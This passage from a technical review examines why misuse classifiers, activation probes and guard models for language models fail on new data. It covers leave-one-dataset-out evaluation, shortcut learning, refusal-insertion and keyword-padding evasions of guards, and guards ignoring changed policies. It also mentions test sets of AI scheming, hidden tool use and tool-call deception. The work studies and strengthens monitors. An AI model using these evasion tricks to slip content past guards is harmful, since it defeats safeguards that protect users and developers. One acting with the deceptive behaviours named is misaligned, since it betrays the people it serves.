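Part of the gap could be an artefact of how Fomin calculated the AUC. He pooled the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers and computed one AUC for all of them. Suppose one classifier scores every attack in its fold 0.4 and every benign prompt 0.1, while another scores them 0.9 and 0.6. Each has a perfect AUC of 1. But once the scores are pooled, the first fold's attacks (0.4) rank below the second fold's benign prompts (0.6). If the four groups are equal in size, a quarter of the pairs of attacks and benign prompts are in the wrong order, and the pooled AUC is 0.75.

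Pooling does less damage in ordinary cross-validation because the classifiers all train on nearly the same mixture and so put their scores on nearly the same scale. Under LODO, the best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, which suggests that the scales differed. It is unclear how much of the 8.4 points this explains.

Other results in the study do not depend on pooling. Fomin calculated a separate AUC for each mixed dataset, and these ranged from 0.994 for Safeguard to 0.655 for BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, code and tables. So on BIPIA the probe was bad at telling attacks from benign prompts. The drops in accuracy don't involve pooled scores either, though some may come from a badly placed threshold rather than from the probe ranking prompts badly. A badly placed threshold is still a failure in a deployed classifier, since the developer has to choose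 the threshold before the new attacks arrive.

LODO may also be too pessimistic, because each of its classifiers trains on fewer sources than the one a developer would deploy. Holding out BIPIA alone removes 29% of the benchmark's attacks from training. Some of Fomin's other choices make the gap look smaller. His average includes benign datasets on which the probe was almost perfect under either method. About a tenth of the benchmark is exact duplicates shared between benign datasets, so even under LODO some test prompts had copies in the training data. For most of the models, he also chose the layer with the best LODO accuracy.

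The choice of datasets probably matters more than any of this. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) results apply to a future source only if the same process could have produced both that source and the ones in the benchmark. Fomin warns that LODO understates the problem when the datasets were built by similar methods, and that it could understate or overstate the problem when they don't resemble real traffic.

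Seventeen datasets is also a small sample. Fomin reports a confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for Llama's LODO AUC, but that interval assumes the 105,000 prompts are independent draws. An estimate of performance on a new dataset should count each dataset as one draw. On the six datasets that contain only attacks, the Llama probe's recall was 43%, 56%, 71%, 79%, 91% and 99%. The mean is 73%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 51% to 95%. The study is good evidence that cross-validation was far too optimistic on these datasets, but much weaker evidence of how large the gap will be on others.

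### Random, grouped and category splits

LODO is still a fairly mild test, because the training data may include datasets similar to the one left out. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of direct requests for harmful help. Fomin therefore also tried leaving out whole categories.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
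| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Accuracy on harmful requests fell by more than 26 points, so much of the probe's success on each of these two datasets seems to have come from training on the other. Accuracy on jailbreaks and indirect injections hardly changed, perhaps because the datasets within those categories have little in common. Recall on LLMail rose by about 10 points when Fomin also removed the other two injection datasets. Differences within a category were often larger than differences between categories. With one dataset left out at a time, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, even though people would describe both in the same words.

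The right split depends on what the developer expects to change. A random split suits estimates of performance on more traffic from known sources. Leaving out datasets better shows how the classifier will handle a familiar kind of attack from a new source, and leaving out categories better shows how it will handle an unfamiliar kind of attack. For malware, where files carry dates, researchers also train on older examples and test on newer ones.

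One number can't summarise performance across these splits. For Llama, the same training method on the same prompts gives a pooled AUC of 0.996 with random folds, 0.912 with datasets left out, and about 0.884 with categories left out.

### Choosing a classifier without data from the target

Developers also use cross-validation to choose between candidates, such as different layers or training settings. If the scores don't predict performance on new misuse, the choice may be wrong as well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this problem in image recognition. They used seven datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the last, and compared three ways of choosing the settings:

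- Set aside part of each training domain and choose the settings that do best on these parts combined. This assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- Leave out each training domain in turn and choose the settings with the best average on the domain left out. This assumes that all the domains, including the new one, come from a common process.
- Choose the settings that do best on examples from the new domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle, and do not consider it a valid method, because it requires the data that the developer is supposed to lack.

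"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared nine algorithms, most of them designed to generalise to new domains, by training 45,900 networks. None beat ordinary training by more than about a point on average when settings were chosen the same way. For ordinary training, average accuracy on the new domain was 67.0% when settings were chosen using held-out data from the training domains, 63.8% when they were chosen by cross-validation that left out one training domain at a time, and 68.9% when they were chosen using data from the new domain itself.

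Leaving out domains did worst, which is surprising because it imitates the real task most closely. Most of the difference comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which the relationship between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Without that dataset, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. So the experiment shows only that leaving out domains brought no benefit, not that it is a bad way to choose a classifier. A method can give a more realistic estimate of how well a classifier generalises without being any better at picking the best of several similar candidates.

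*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) selected models using validation data from the training domains to avoid leaking information about the test data, but acknowledged that this may not be the best guide and described better selection as a fundamental open problem. Fomin's results for Llama show why selection is hard, since no combination of layer and prompt position was best for every dataset. Under LODO, a probe on layer 19 correctly classified 7% of BIPIA, while one on layer 31 correctly classified 63%. Reading the activations at the very end of the prompt, after the markers that introduce the model's reply, raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%.

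A developer can choose the combination with the best LODO average, as Fomin did for most of his models. The winning score then slightly overestimates future performance, because the highest of several scores is likely to be high partly by chance. An unbiased estimate requires at least one more dataset that the developer used for neither training nor selection.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

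Even a careful developer may have no basis for choosing one classifier over another. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that perform equally well on held-out data from the familiar distribution. The earlier Base64 example, in which one classifier flags all encoded text and the other flags none, is artificial, but D'Amour and colleagues showed that classifiers that match on familiar data and differ on other inputs also arise by accident.

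"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them. The copies that did best on ordinary images did not reliably do best on damaged images. Ten copies of a system for detecting eye disease showed a similar pattern, varying more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

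Language models behaved the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then measured the correlation between each version's tendency to link "he" or "she" with particular jobs and the real share of women in those jobs. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others despite having nearly the same accuracy.

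Underspecification is a different problem from a shortcut that works on all the familiar data. If recognising Enron emails raises the cross-validation score, training for a high score pushes the classifier towards recognising them. When the problem is underspecification, a classifier that generalises well may have the same score as one that does not, and which one training produces is arbitrary. Fixing the shortcut requires different training data or a different objective. For underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use inputs designed to check one particular behaviour, such as coping with a new type of camera.

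Fomin's main probes scored almost the same in cross-validation on two language models but performed very differently on attacks from a dataset left out of training. The cross-validated AUC was 0.998 for the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B and 0.996 for the one on Llama-3.1-8B. When Fomin left InjecAgent out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen probe caught none. Retraining either probe with a new random seed would not reveal this kind of difference, because logistic regression always gives the same weights for the same data.

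## What do classifiers learn in place of harmfulness?

Classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not what makes an input misuse. Training only reduces a classifier's error on labelled examples, and relying on a shortcut can reduce it as much as relying on signs of real harm. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from many fields. In one, a network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. This helped it predict pneumonia because some of those hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, but it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

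Shortcuts are harder to notice than overfitting. An overfitted classifier makes more errors on new examples from the same source than on its training data, so ordinary testing detects the problem. A classifier that relies on a shortcut also does well on those new examples, and fails only on data from a different source.

### A toy dataset

Suppose a developer has 100 harmful prompts that all begin with "How to" and 100 benign prompts, none of which begin that way. Each harmful prompt also contains one of 50 dangerous words, such as "ransomware", and each word appears in two prompts. No benign prompt contains any of these words. The opening and the presence of a dangerous word each predict the labels perfectly, so the data doesn't show which of them matters.

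The developer trains a logistic regression with one weight for "How to", one for each dangerous word, and an offset. All of these start at zero, and each training step changes a weight in proportion to

(1/n) Σ (y − p)·x

where y is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for benign ones, p is the classifier's current score, and x is 1 if the prompt has the feature and 0 otherwise. At the start, every p is 0.5. "How to" appears in 100 harmful prompts, so its sum comes to 100 × 0.5 / 200 = 0.25. Each dangerous word appears in two, so its sum is only 0.005. This ratio of 50 to 1 lasts throughout training, because all the harmful prompts always have the same score. When the weight on "How to" reaches 10, each dangerous word has a weight of 0.2 and the offset is about −5.

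| Prompt | Total before squashing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "How to" with a dangerous word | 10 + 0.2 − 5 = 5.2 | 0.99 |
| Benign prompt from the training data | −5 | 0.01 |
| "How to bake bread" | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0.99 |
| "Write some ransomware" | 0.2 − 5 = −4.8 | 0.01 |

The classifier labels every prompt in the dataset correctly and would also score perfectly in cross-validation, but it flags the bread recipe and misses the ransomware. More training barely helps, because y − p for harmful prompts has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.005, so the weights on the dangerous words now grow at roughly a hundredth of their original rate.

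When an easy cue lets a classifier label its training examples correctly, the classifier no longer makes the errors from which it would have learned other cues. Researchers call this gradient starvation. A related idea is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit simple features before complex ones. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) offers both as an intuitive explanation of why language models in safety training come to rely on formatting and words like "exploit" before they learn to recognise harmful intent.

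### Keywords in real training data

The training data of WildGuard, a widely used guard model, contain the reverse of the toy pattern. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, scored each word w by how strongly it goes with each label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y|w) / p(y) )

A word scores high for a label if the two often occur together and the word makes the label more likely. The five items most associated with safe prompts were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmful prompts were more often commands, such as "Write a blog post" followed by something objectionable.

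To find out whether guard models use these words, Tasawong and colleagues added up to 100 safe-associated words to the end of 683 harmful prompts. Each prompt still contained the full harmful request, but the guard model NemoGuard eventually accepted 135 of them. Judging by its usual recall on this benchmark, it would have accepted about 40 without the added words. WildGuard was much less affected and accepted 20.

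WildGuard had higher precision on the benchmark whose safe prompts were closer in vocabulary to its training data. Safe-associated words made up 33% of the words in its safe training prompts, 29% in the safe prompts of the benchmark XSTest, and 15% in those of ORBench. Its precision was 98% on XSTest and 40% on ORBench. The comparison is rough, because precision also depends on the share of a benchmark's prompts that are harmful.

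### Three experiments on activation probes

Wang and colleagues argue that activation probes rely on superficial patterns too. Their probes caught at most 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two datasets not used in training. The researchers had trained each probe on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful questions from one other dataset, with at most 500 examples of each. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless instructions in Dolly, which was also unfamiliar, so most of their errors were harmful requests they missed.

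In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same datasets. These classifiers count how often words and short sequences of words occur in harmful and benign prompts, then combine the frequencies as if the words were independent. The classifiers' accuracy on held-out examples ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore score well on these datasets without representing anything about harm beyond word counts.

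This does not show that the probes use the same cues. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, separate three claims: that a cue predicts the labels, that a guard's decisions correlate with the cue, and that changing only the cue changes the decisions. They tested all three on AgentDojo-Traj, a dataset of actions by AI agents in four domains, including banking. A lookup table of which tool names go with unsafe actions had an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 when training and test data mixed the domains. The F1 fell to 0.50 when they excluded the test domain from the training data.

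Demirkiran and Ernstberger also looked at a tag that marks text from outside sources. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a guard, blocked safe actions 74 percentage points more often when the tag appeared in the agent's history. When they reworded the tag in 64 cases, Haiku's block rate fell by only 8 points overall and by about 17 points on safe actions. The new tag still marked the text as external, so this tests the effect of the exact wording, not of the warning itself. The block rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did not change on average. Most of the 74-point difference therefore seems to come from something other than the tag's wording.

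The second experiment by Wang and colleagues, the bomb-to-bread test described earlier, does edit the inputs. GPT-4o made harmful questions innocent but kept their grammar and length. The probes had been at least 98% accurate on the harmful originals, but they classified only 8% to 37% of the edited questions as benign and wrongly flagged the rest as harmful. Accuracy therefore fell by 63 to 91 points. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless questions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the edited questions in much the same way as the original type of probe.

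This is good evidence that sentence form affects the probes, but some of the edited questions may have been strange enough to affect the score. GPT-4o was told to replace dangerous words with innocent ones that look or sound similar, and was given "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. The rephrasing test also covered only harmless questions, so it doesn't show whether rephrasing a harmful question is enough to get it past the probe.

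The third experiment used XSTest's safe questions, which contain alarming words in innocent contexts, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of them. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words from prompts reduced the AUC of probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is worse than chance, because the probes ranked most benign prompts above malicious ones.

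### Narrow data or a weak method?

The poor results on unfamiliar datasets may be due as much to narrow training data as to the probes themselves. Each probe was trained on one harmful and one benign dataset, so it could succeed just by recognising which dataset an input came from. The choice of harmful dataset made a large difference. Across the seven language models that Wang and colleagues tested, probes caught an average of 21% of HarmBench after training on BeaverTailsEval and 3% after training on ForbiddenQuestions.

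Wang and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B that caught 15% to 42% of AdvBench and 7.5% to 29% of HarmBench. Fomin trained a probe on the same language model with a much wider range of datasets, and it caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when he left each of them out of training. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that more varied data help considerably. Varied data did not solve the problem, though, because Fomin's probe still missed 57% of HarmBench.

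The language models seem to contain more information about harm than these probes extract. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The test did not include the edited questions or XSTest, where the models might have shown some of the same weaknesses as the probes.

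### Refusals that hide harmful responses

Guard models that check responses can learn a different shortcut, which is to treat a response as safe if it contains a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how training data is built. Developers often get safe responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without it, which tend to comply.

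| | Labelled harmful | Labelled unharmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 10,651 |
| No refusal | 8,341 | 2,294 |

In GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner family of guard models, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. But a response can begin with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then comply.

Feng, Zang and colleagues tested nine guard models from six families by inserting a refusal sentence into harmful responses. They tried three refusals and counted a failure if any of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they inserted three other sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris." The table gives the failure rates on 282 harmful responses from WildGuard's test data, with the sentence inserted at the beginning of each response.

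| Guard model | Refusal inserted | Control inserted |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

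WildGuard caught 67% of these responses before the edits. It would catch about 30% if someone could try all three refusals on each response. On a second dataset, its failure rate reached 59% when the refusal came at the end, although the control sentences were tested only at the beginning.

The effect grew as the refusal became more complete. Inserting "I cannot" changed WildGuard's verdict on 5% of the harmful responses. Inserting "I cannot fulfill your request" changed it on 21%, and putting an apology before that sentence raised the figure to 38%. The fragment "fulfill your request" had no effect, so the change in verdicts doesn't come from those words alone.

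The two Nemotron models were trained on Aegis2, a dataset that includes 5,200 safe responses added because they do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or offering other help. Refusals affected these models little more than the control sentences did. This is consistent with the shortcut coming from the training data, but the models also differ from the others in other ways. A stronger test would be to train the same model with and without the added responses.

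### Supplying the missing combinations

In each case, the training data lack some combination of cue and label, and reweighting the existing examples can't supply it. The toy dataset has no benign "How to" prompts and no harmful prompts with any other opening, and WildGuard's data have no harmful responses that contain refusals.

Developers can look for shortcuts if the data contain even a few examples where a cue is present but the correct label differs from the one usually associated with it. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a screening test that uses these examples. If the classifier predicts the label associated with the cue more often on them than on examples without the cue, it may be relying on the cue. Where no such examples exist, developers have to create them.

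Hard negatives, which Google also used to train its Gemini probes, supply one of the combinations missing from the toy dataset. If the developer adds 100 benign prompts that begin "How to", only half of the "How to" prompts are harmful, so the classifier can no longer separate harmful from benign prompts by flagging that opening. But every prompt with a different opening is still benign, so the classifier can still learn to let all of those through. Hard negatives therefore reduce false alarms, but the developer also needs harmful examples that look like the benign ones to reduce missed misuse.

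Paired examples go further by matching each harmful prompt with a benign one that is as similar as possible. For a classifier that uses a weighted sum, the difference between their totals before squashing is

w · (x_harmful − x_benign)

To put two prompts on opposite sides of the threshold, a classifier must use something that differs between them. If both begin with "How to", the opening can't help separate them.

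*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that the company Astroware built around this idea. Its source data include 155,769 benign twins, which keep the topic and alarming vocabulary of a harmful prompt but change the intent. An arson request might have a twin about how investigators detect accelerants. The developers use a grouped split, which keeps both prompts in a pair and all their translations in the same partition of the data.

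When a harmful prompt is paired with a benign twin, a classifier can learn a shortcut from the difference between them. HaloGuard's benign twins take one of nine legitimate angles, such as legal, historical or clinical, so a classifier might learn that anything with a scholarly tone is safe. The developers try to prevent this by applying the same disguises, including research pretexts, role-play and Base64, to both harmful and benign prompts.

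An early version of the training data contained translations of harmful prompts but not of benign ones, and the model became almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. The data now includes translations of both prompts in each harmful-benign pair. However, 45% of the English records in the released dataset are harmful, compared with 25% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so language is still correlated with the label, with English now the more likely to be harmful.

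Similarly, if every source supplies harmful and benign examples in similar proportions, recognising the source doesn't help a classifier predict the label. Each of Fomin's single-class datasets contains only harmful or only benign examples, so recognising the dataset is enough to predict the label.

HaloGuard's developers report that their smaller model misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of benign ones, averaged over seven benchmarks. These figures describe the whole training method, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed. At least four of the benchmarks also weren't entirely unfamiliar, because HaloGuard's synthetic data was modelled on prompts from their training portions.

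Some more direct evidence supports training on pairs. *SafetyPairs* (2025) presents over 1,500 pairs of images that differ only in whether they are safe, and finds that small guard models learn from fewer examples when trained on them. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that paired training made probes much better at separating prompts with the same vocabulary but different intent, though it describes this as a preliminary pilot. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses groups of paraphrases instead of contrasting pairs. It finds that guard models' scores change when a response is merely reworded, and proposes training them to give every paraphrase the same score, which requires no new labels.

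### Removing a shortcut after training

Developers can also try to correct a classifier they have already trained. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its keywords. They then subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. The keywords had contributed to some correct decisions as well as errors, so each correction improved either precision or recall but worsened the other. At the strongest setting, correcting for harmful-associated words raised WildGuard's average precision from 69% to 75% but lowered its recall from 94% to 86%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised recall to 95% and lowered precision to 65%.

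The refusal shortcut was easier to remove. Feng, Zang and colleagues used about 300 examples in which the shortcut changed a verdict to find the parts of each guard model most responsible for it, and switched those parts off. Across seven guards, the average failure rate when a response began with a refusal fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. It also fell for refusals in the middle and at the end, which the procedure had not used. Average F1 on unmodified responses stayed at about 0.75, while recall rose from 72% to 77%, so precision probably fell somewhat. To use this method, a developer must know what the shortcut is and have examples of it changing the guard's verdict.

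## How well do guard models detect misuse and apply policies they were not trained on?

Guard models tend to catch much less of a new kind of misuse than of the kinds in their training data. They also often apply new policies badly, sometimes worse than the general language models they were built from. Both problems are hard to measure in released guards because outsiders usually don't know what the training data contained. An attack that a researcher thinks is new may already be in that data. If it is new, developers can train the next version on it, and the attack then no longer tests how well that version generalises.

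### A guard with known gaps

Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on data they controlled. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), includes 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They took prompts from a public dataset, had a language model write responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used another model to score how harmful each response was. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data and used them for testing.

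Feng and colleagues used a judge model to check a sample of the training data for each kind of failure they had meant to exclude. The judge found "controlling" responses in 7.8% of conversations and each of the other six kinds in less than 3%. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the judge. Pre-training, in which the underlying language models learned to predict huge amounts of ordinary text, may still have included similar examples. The researchers argue that a guard learns what to flag mostly from later training, so excluding a kind of failure from that training still simulates a new one.

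The table gives results for a guard built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Its threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations from the familiar source.

| Kind of conversation | What the assistant does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | Gives harmful answers like those in the training data | 90.8% |
| Controlling | Steers users into actions that harm them | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% |
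| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool use | Uses a tool without telling the user, for example to email their data to a third party | 2.8% |
| Tool-call deception | Claims that a tool worked when it returned an error | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security flaw | 0.0% |

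Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8%, which includes the familiar unsafe conversations. The average for the seven excluded kinds alone is 31.3%. Setting the threshold to flag 2% of safe conversations raises the reported average to 44.1%.

The most relevant result for misuse is the fall from 91% on familiar unsafe conversations to 46% on jailbreaks, because only the jailbreaks involve misuse by a user. The near-zero results may have little bearing on harmful requests.

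Those near-zero results do seem to come from a shortcut. In one test conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard had learned to treat tool calls as safe, because the ones in its training data always succeeded and had safe labels. The guard also flagged none of the 500 harmless conversations in Swahili, so unfamiliarity alone did not raise an input's score. The researchers therefore also tried combining guards with OOD detectors, which score unfamiliarity directly.

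### Does more varied training data help?

Commercial guards train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, so they may generalise better. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven excluded kinds to the training data and measuring recall on the seventh, repeating the test for each kind. Average recall on the kind left out rose from 31.3% to 51.8%.

However, some of the seven kinds resemble each other. Adding only hidden tool use to the training data raised recall on tool-call deception from 0.6% to 28.4%. Adding all six other kinds raised it to 30.7%, so nearly all the gain came from the one similar dataset.

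To test whether variety helps beyond this, they trained six separate guards, each with one of the other kinds of data added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. Both this method and the single guard trained on everything benefit from similar datasets, but only the single guard can combine what it learns from all of them.

| Kind left out | Original guard | Any of six guards, each trained on one other kind | One guard trained on all six other kinds |
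|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Tool-call deception | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

The single guard did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, and worse on jailbreaks. The comparison is slightly unfair to the single guard, because six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%. But Gemma 2 9B was the language model on which the single guard compared best. On the other five that Feng and colleagues tried, the single guard's average was within about 2.5 points of the six guards' average, and scheming was the only category in which the single guard did better on all five.

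More varied data therefore helps, but mainly when it includes something close to the new failure. Fomin's probe showed the same dependence on similar training data when tested on harmful requests. Training on hundreds of kinds instead of seven might have a larger effect.

### Released guards on public and new prompts

Researchers can test released guards on prompts they write themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

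These accuracy figures are misleading because the two sets contain different shares of benign prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that flags almost nothing gets the benign prompts right, so its accuracy is lower on the new set even if it detects misuse just as well. Young also reports each guard's overall accuracy on harmful prompts, which allows us to calculate approximate recall. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the 10 benign new prompts.

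| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
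| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall hardly changed. Qwen3Guard's recall fell from about 90% to about a third. The guards with the smallest drops are not obviously better choices for new attacks. For example, Granite Guardian 3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in either set, but it classified only 66% of the benign ones correctly, and in 11% of cases it answered like an ordinary chatbot instead of giving a verdict.

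With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error on each new accuracy score is about 8 points. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B's 6.5-point drop could therefore be chance, but Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop is too large for that. The real margin is probably wider because many of the prompts share a framing. For example, 47 present the harmful request as research.

Young suspects contamination, with the guards having trained on the public prompts or close copies of them. This is plausible because most of the harmful public prompts are jailbreaks from published collections, including one that covers 2022 and 2023, so developers had plenty of time to train on them. The three guards with the highest recall on public prompts also lost the most recall on the new ones, as would be expected if they had trained on the public ones, although guards with low recall had less to lose.

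Alternatively, the new prompts may be harder. One public prompt asks for a script that hijacks people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the company's vendor database. The second request could be innocent, so a guard might miss it even if it had never trained on public benchmarks. Young wrote the new prompts with framings he expected to work, and he acknowledges that the gap does not prove contamination.

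In his tests, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across seven sets of instructions around the prompt, yet it fell the most on new prompts. This doesn't support his suggestion that a guard whose accuracy stays stable when those instructions change may generalise better.

### The same harm in a different form

A fairer test would keep the harmful request the same and change only its form. *Poly-Guard* (2025) comes close to this. It takes unsafe examples that five guards had all flagged correctly and applies adversarial changes to them. On average, more than 60% of the altered examples got past Aegis Defensive and LLM Guard, and more than 90% got past a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian. Because the guards had flagged the originals, the difficulty of the subject can't explain these failures.

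The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of changes. *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested 15 guard models on typos, disguised keywords, ciphers, veiled expressions, and attacks built around role-play or coding tasks. Simple changes to the input evaded most of the guards. Adding a single adversarial token got past them 44.5% of the time on average. This figure is for deliberate evasion, so it would overstate the effect of harmless variation in how people write.

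Deployed guards face new disguises and new subjects at the same time. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor trained on about 200,000 records and put into production on 30 March 2026. By June, monitoring had found several threats that got past it, and the researchers selected six for study. Three were new disguises, including requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The other three were subjects that the guard's training had not addressed, such as help with gambling. Decoding or rewriting the input might deal with a new disguise, but a new subject requires changing what the guard counts as misuse.

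### When the policy changes

Guard models receive the policy as text in their prompt, usually as a numbered list of categories, so a developer can in principle change the rules by editing that text. This works only if the guard's verdict depends on the text.

Conventional training does little to make a guard model depend on the policy it is given. A guard computes a verdict f(x, π) from an input x and a policy π. If every training example contains the same policy π₀, training only checks f(x, π₀), and a function that uses x alone can fit the labels equally well. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that each version of Llama Guard was trained and tested within one set of categories. A guard trained and tested this way can score very well without using the policy.

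Liu and colleagues measured the consequences by comparing five guards with the general instruction-following models they were built from. They used two benchmarks. Aegis 2.0 uses categories well covered by the guards' training. The other contains 2,333 examples that test rules for financial services, such as a ban on disclosing confidential information. The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a prompt breaks the policy.

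| Guard model | Familiar policy, guard | Familiar policy, original model | Financial policy, guard | Financial policy, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

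F1, like precision, depends on the share of violations in a dataset, so the fairest comparison is between a guard and its original model on the same data. On the financial policy, four of the five original models beat the guards built from them. The original model behind Llama Guard 3 8B caught 83% of violations where the guard caught 55%, with almost the same precision (79% against 80%), so it wasn't just flagging more prompts.

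The guard models missed the most violations when rules differed most from their training policies. On average, seven models missed 57% of violations of a rule on financial impartiality and 54% for a rule on confidential disclosure, but only 17% for a rule on personal information, which general safety policies also cover.

*LPG* (2026) tests more directly whether verdicts depend on the policy. It took prompts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict changed to safe. The general model Qwen3-4B then gave the correct verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guard designed for custom policies, did so in only 36% and still called the prompt unsafe in the rest.

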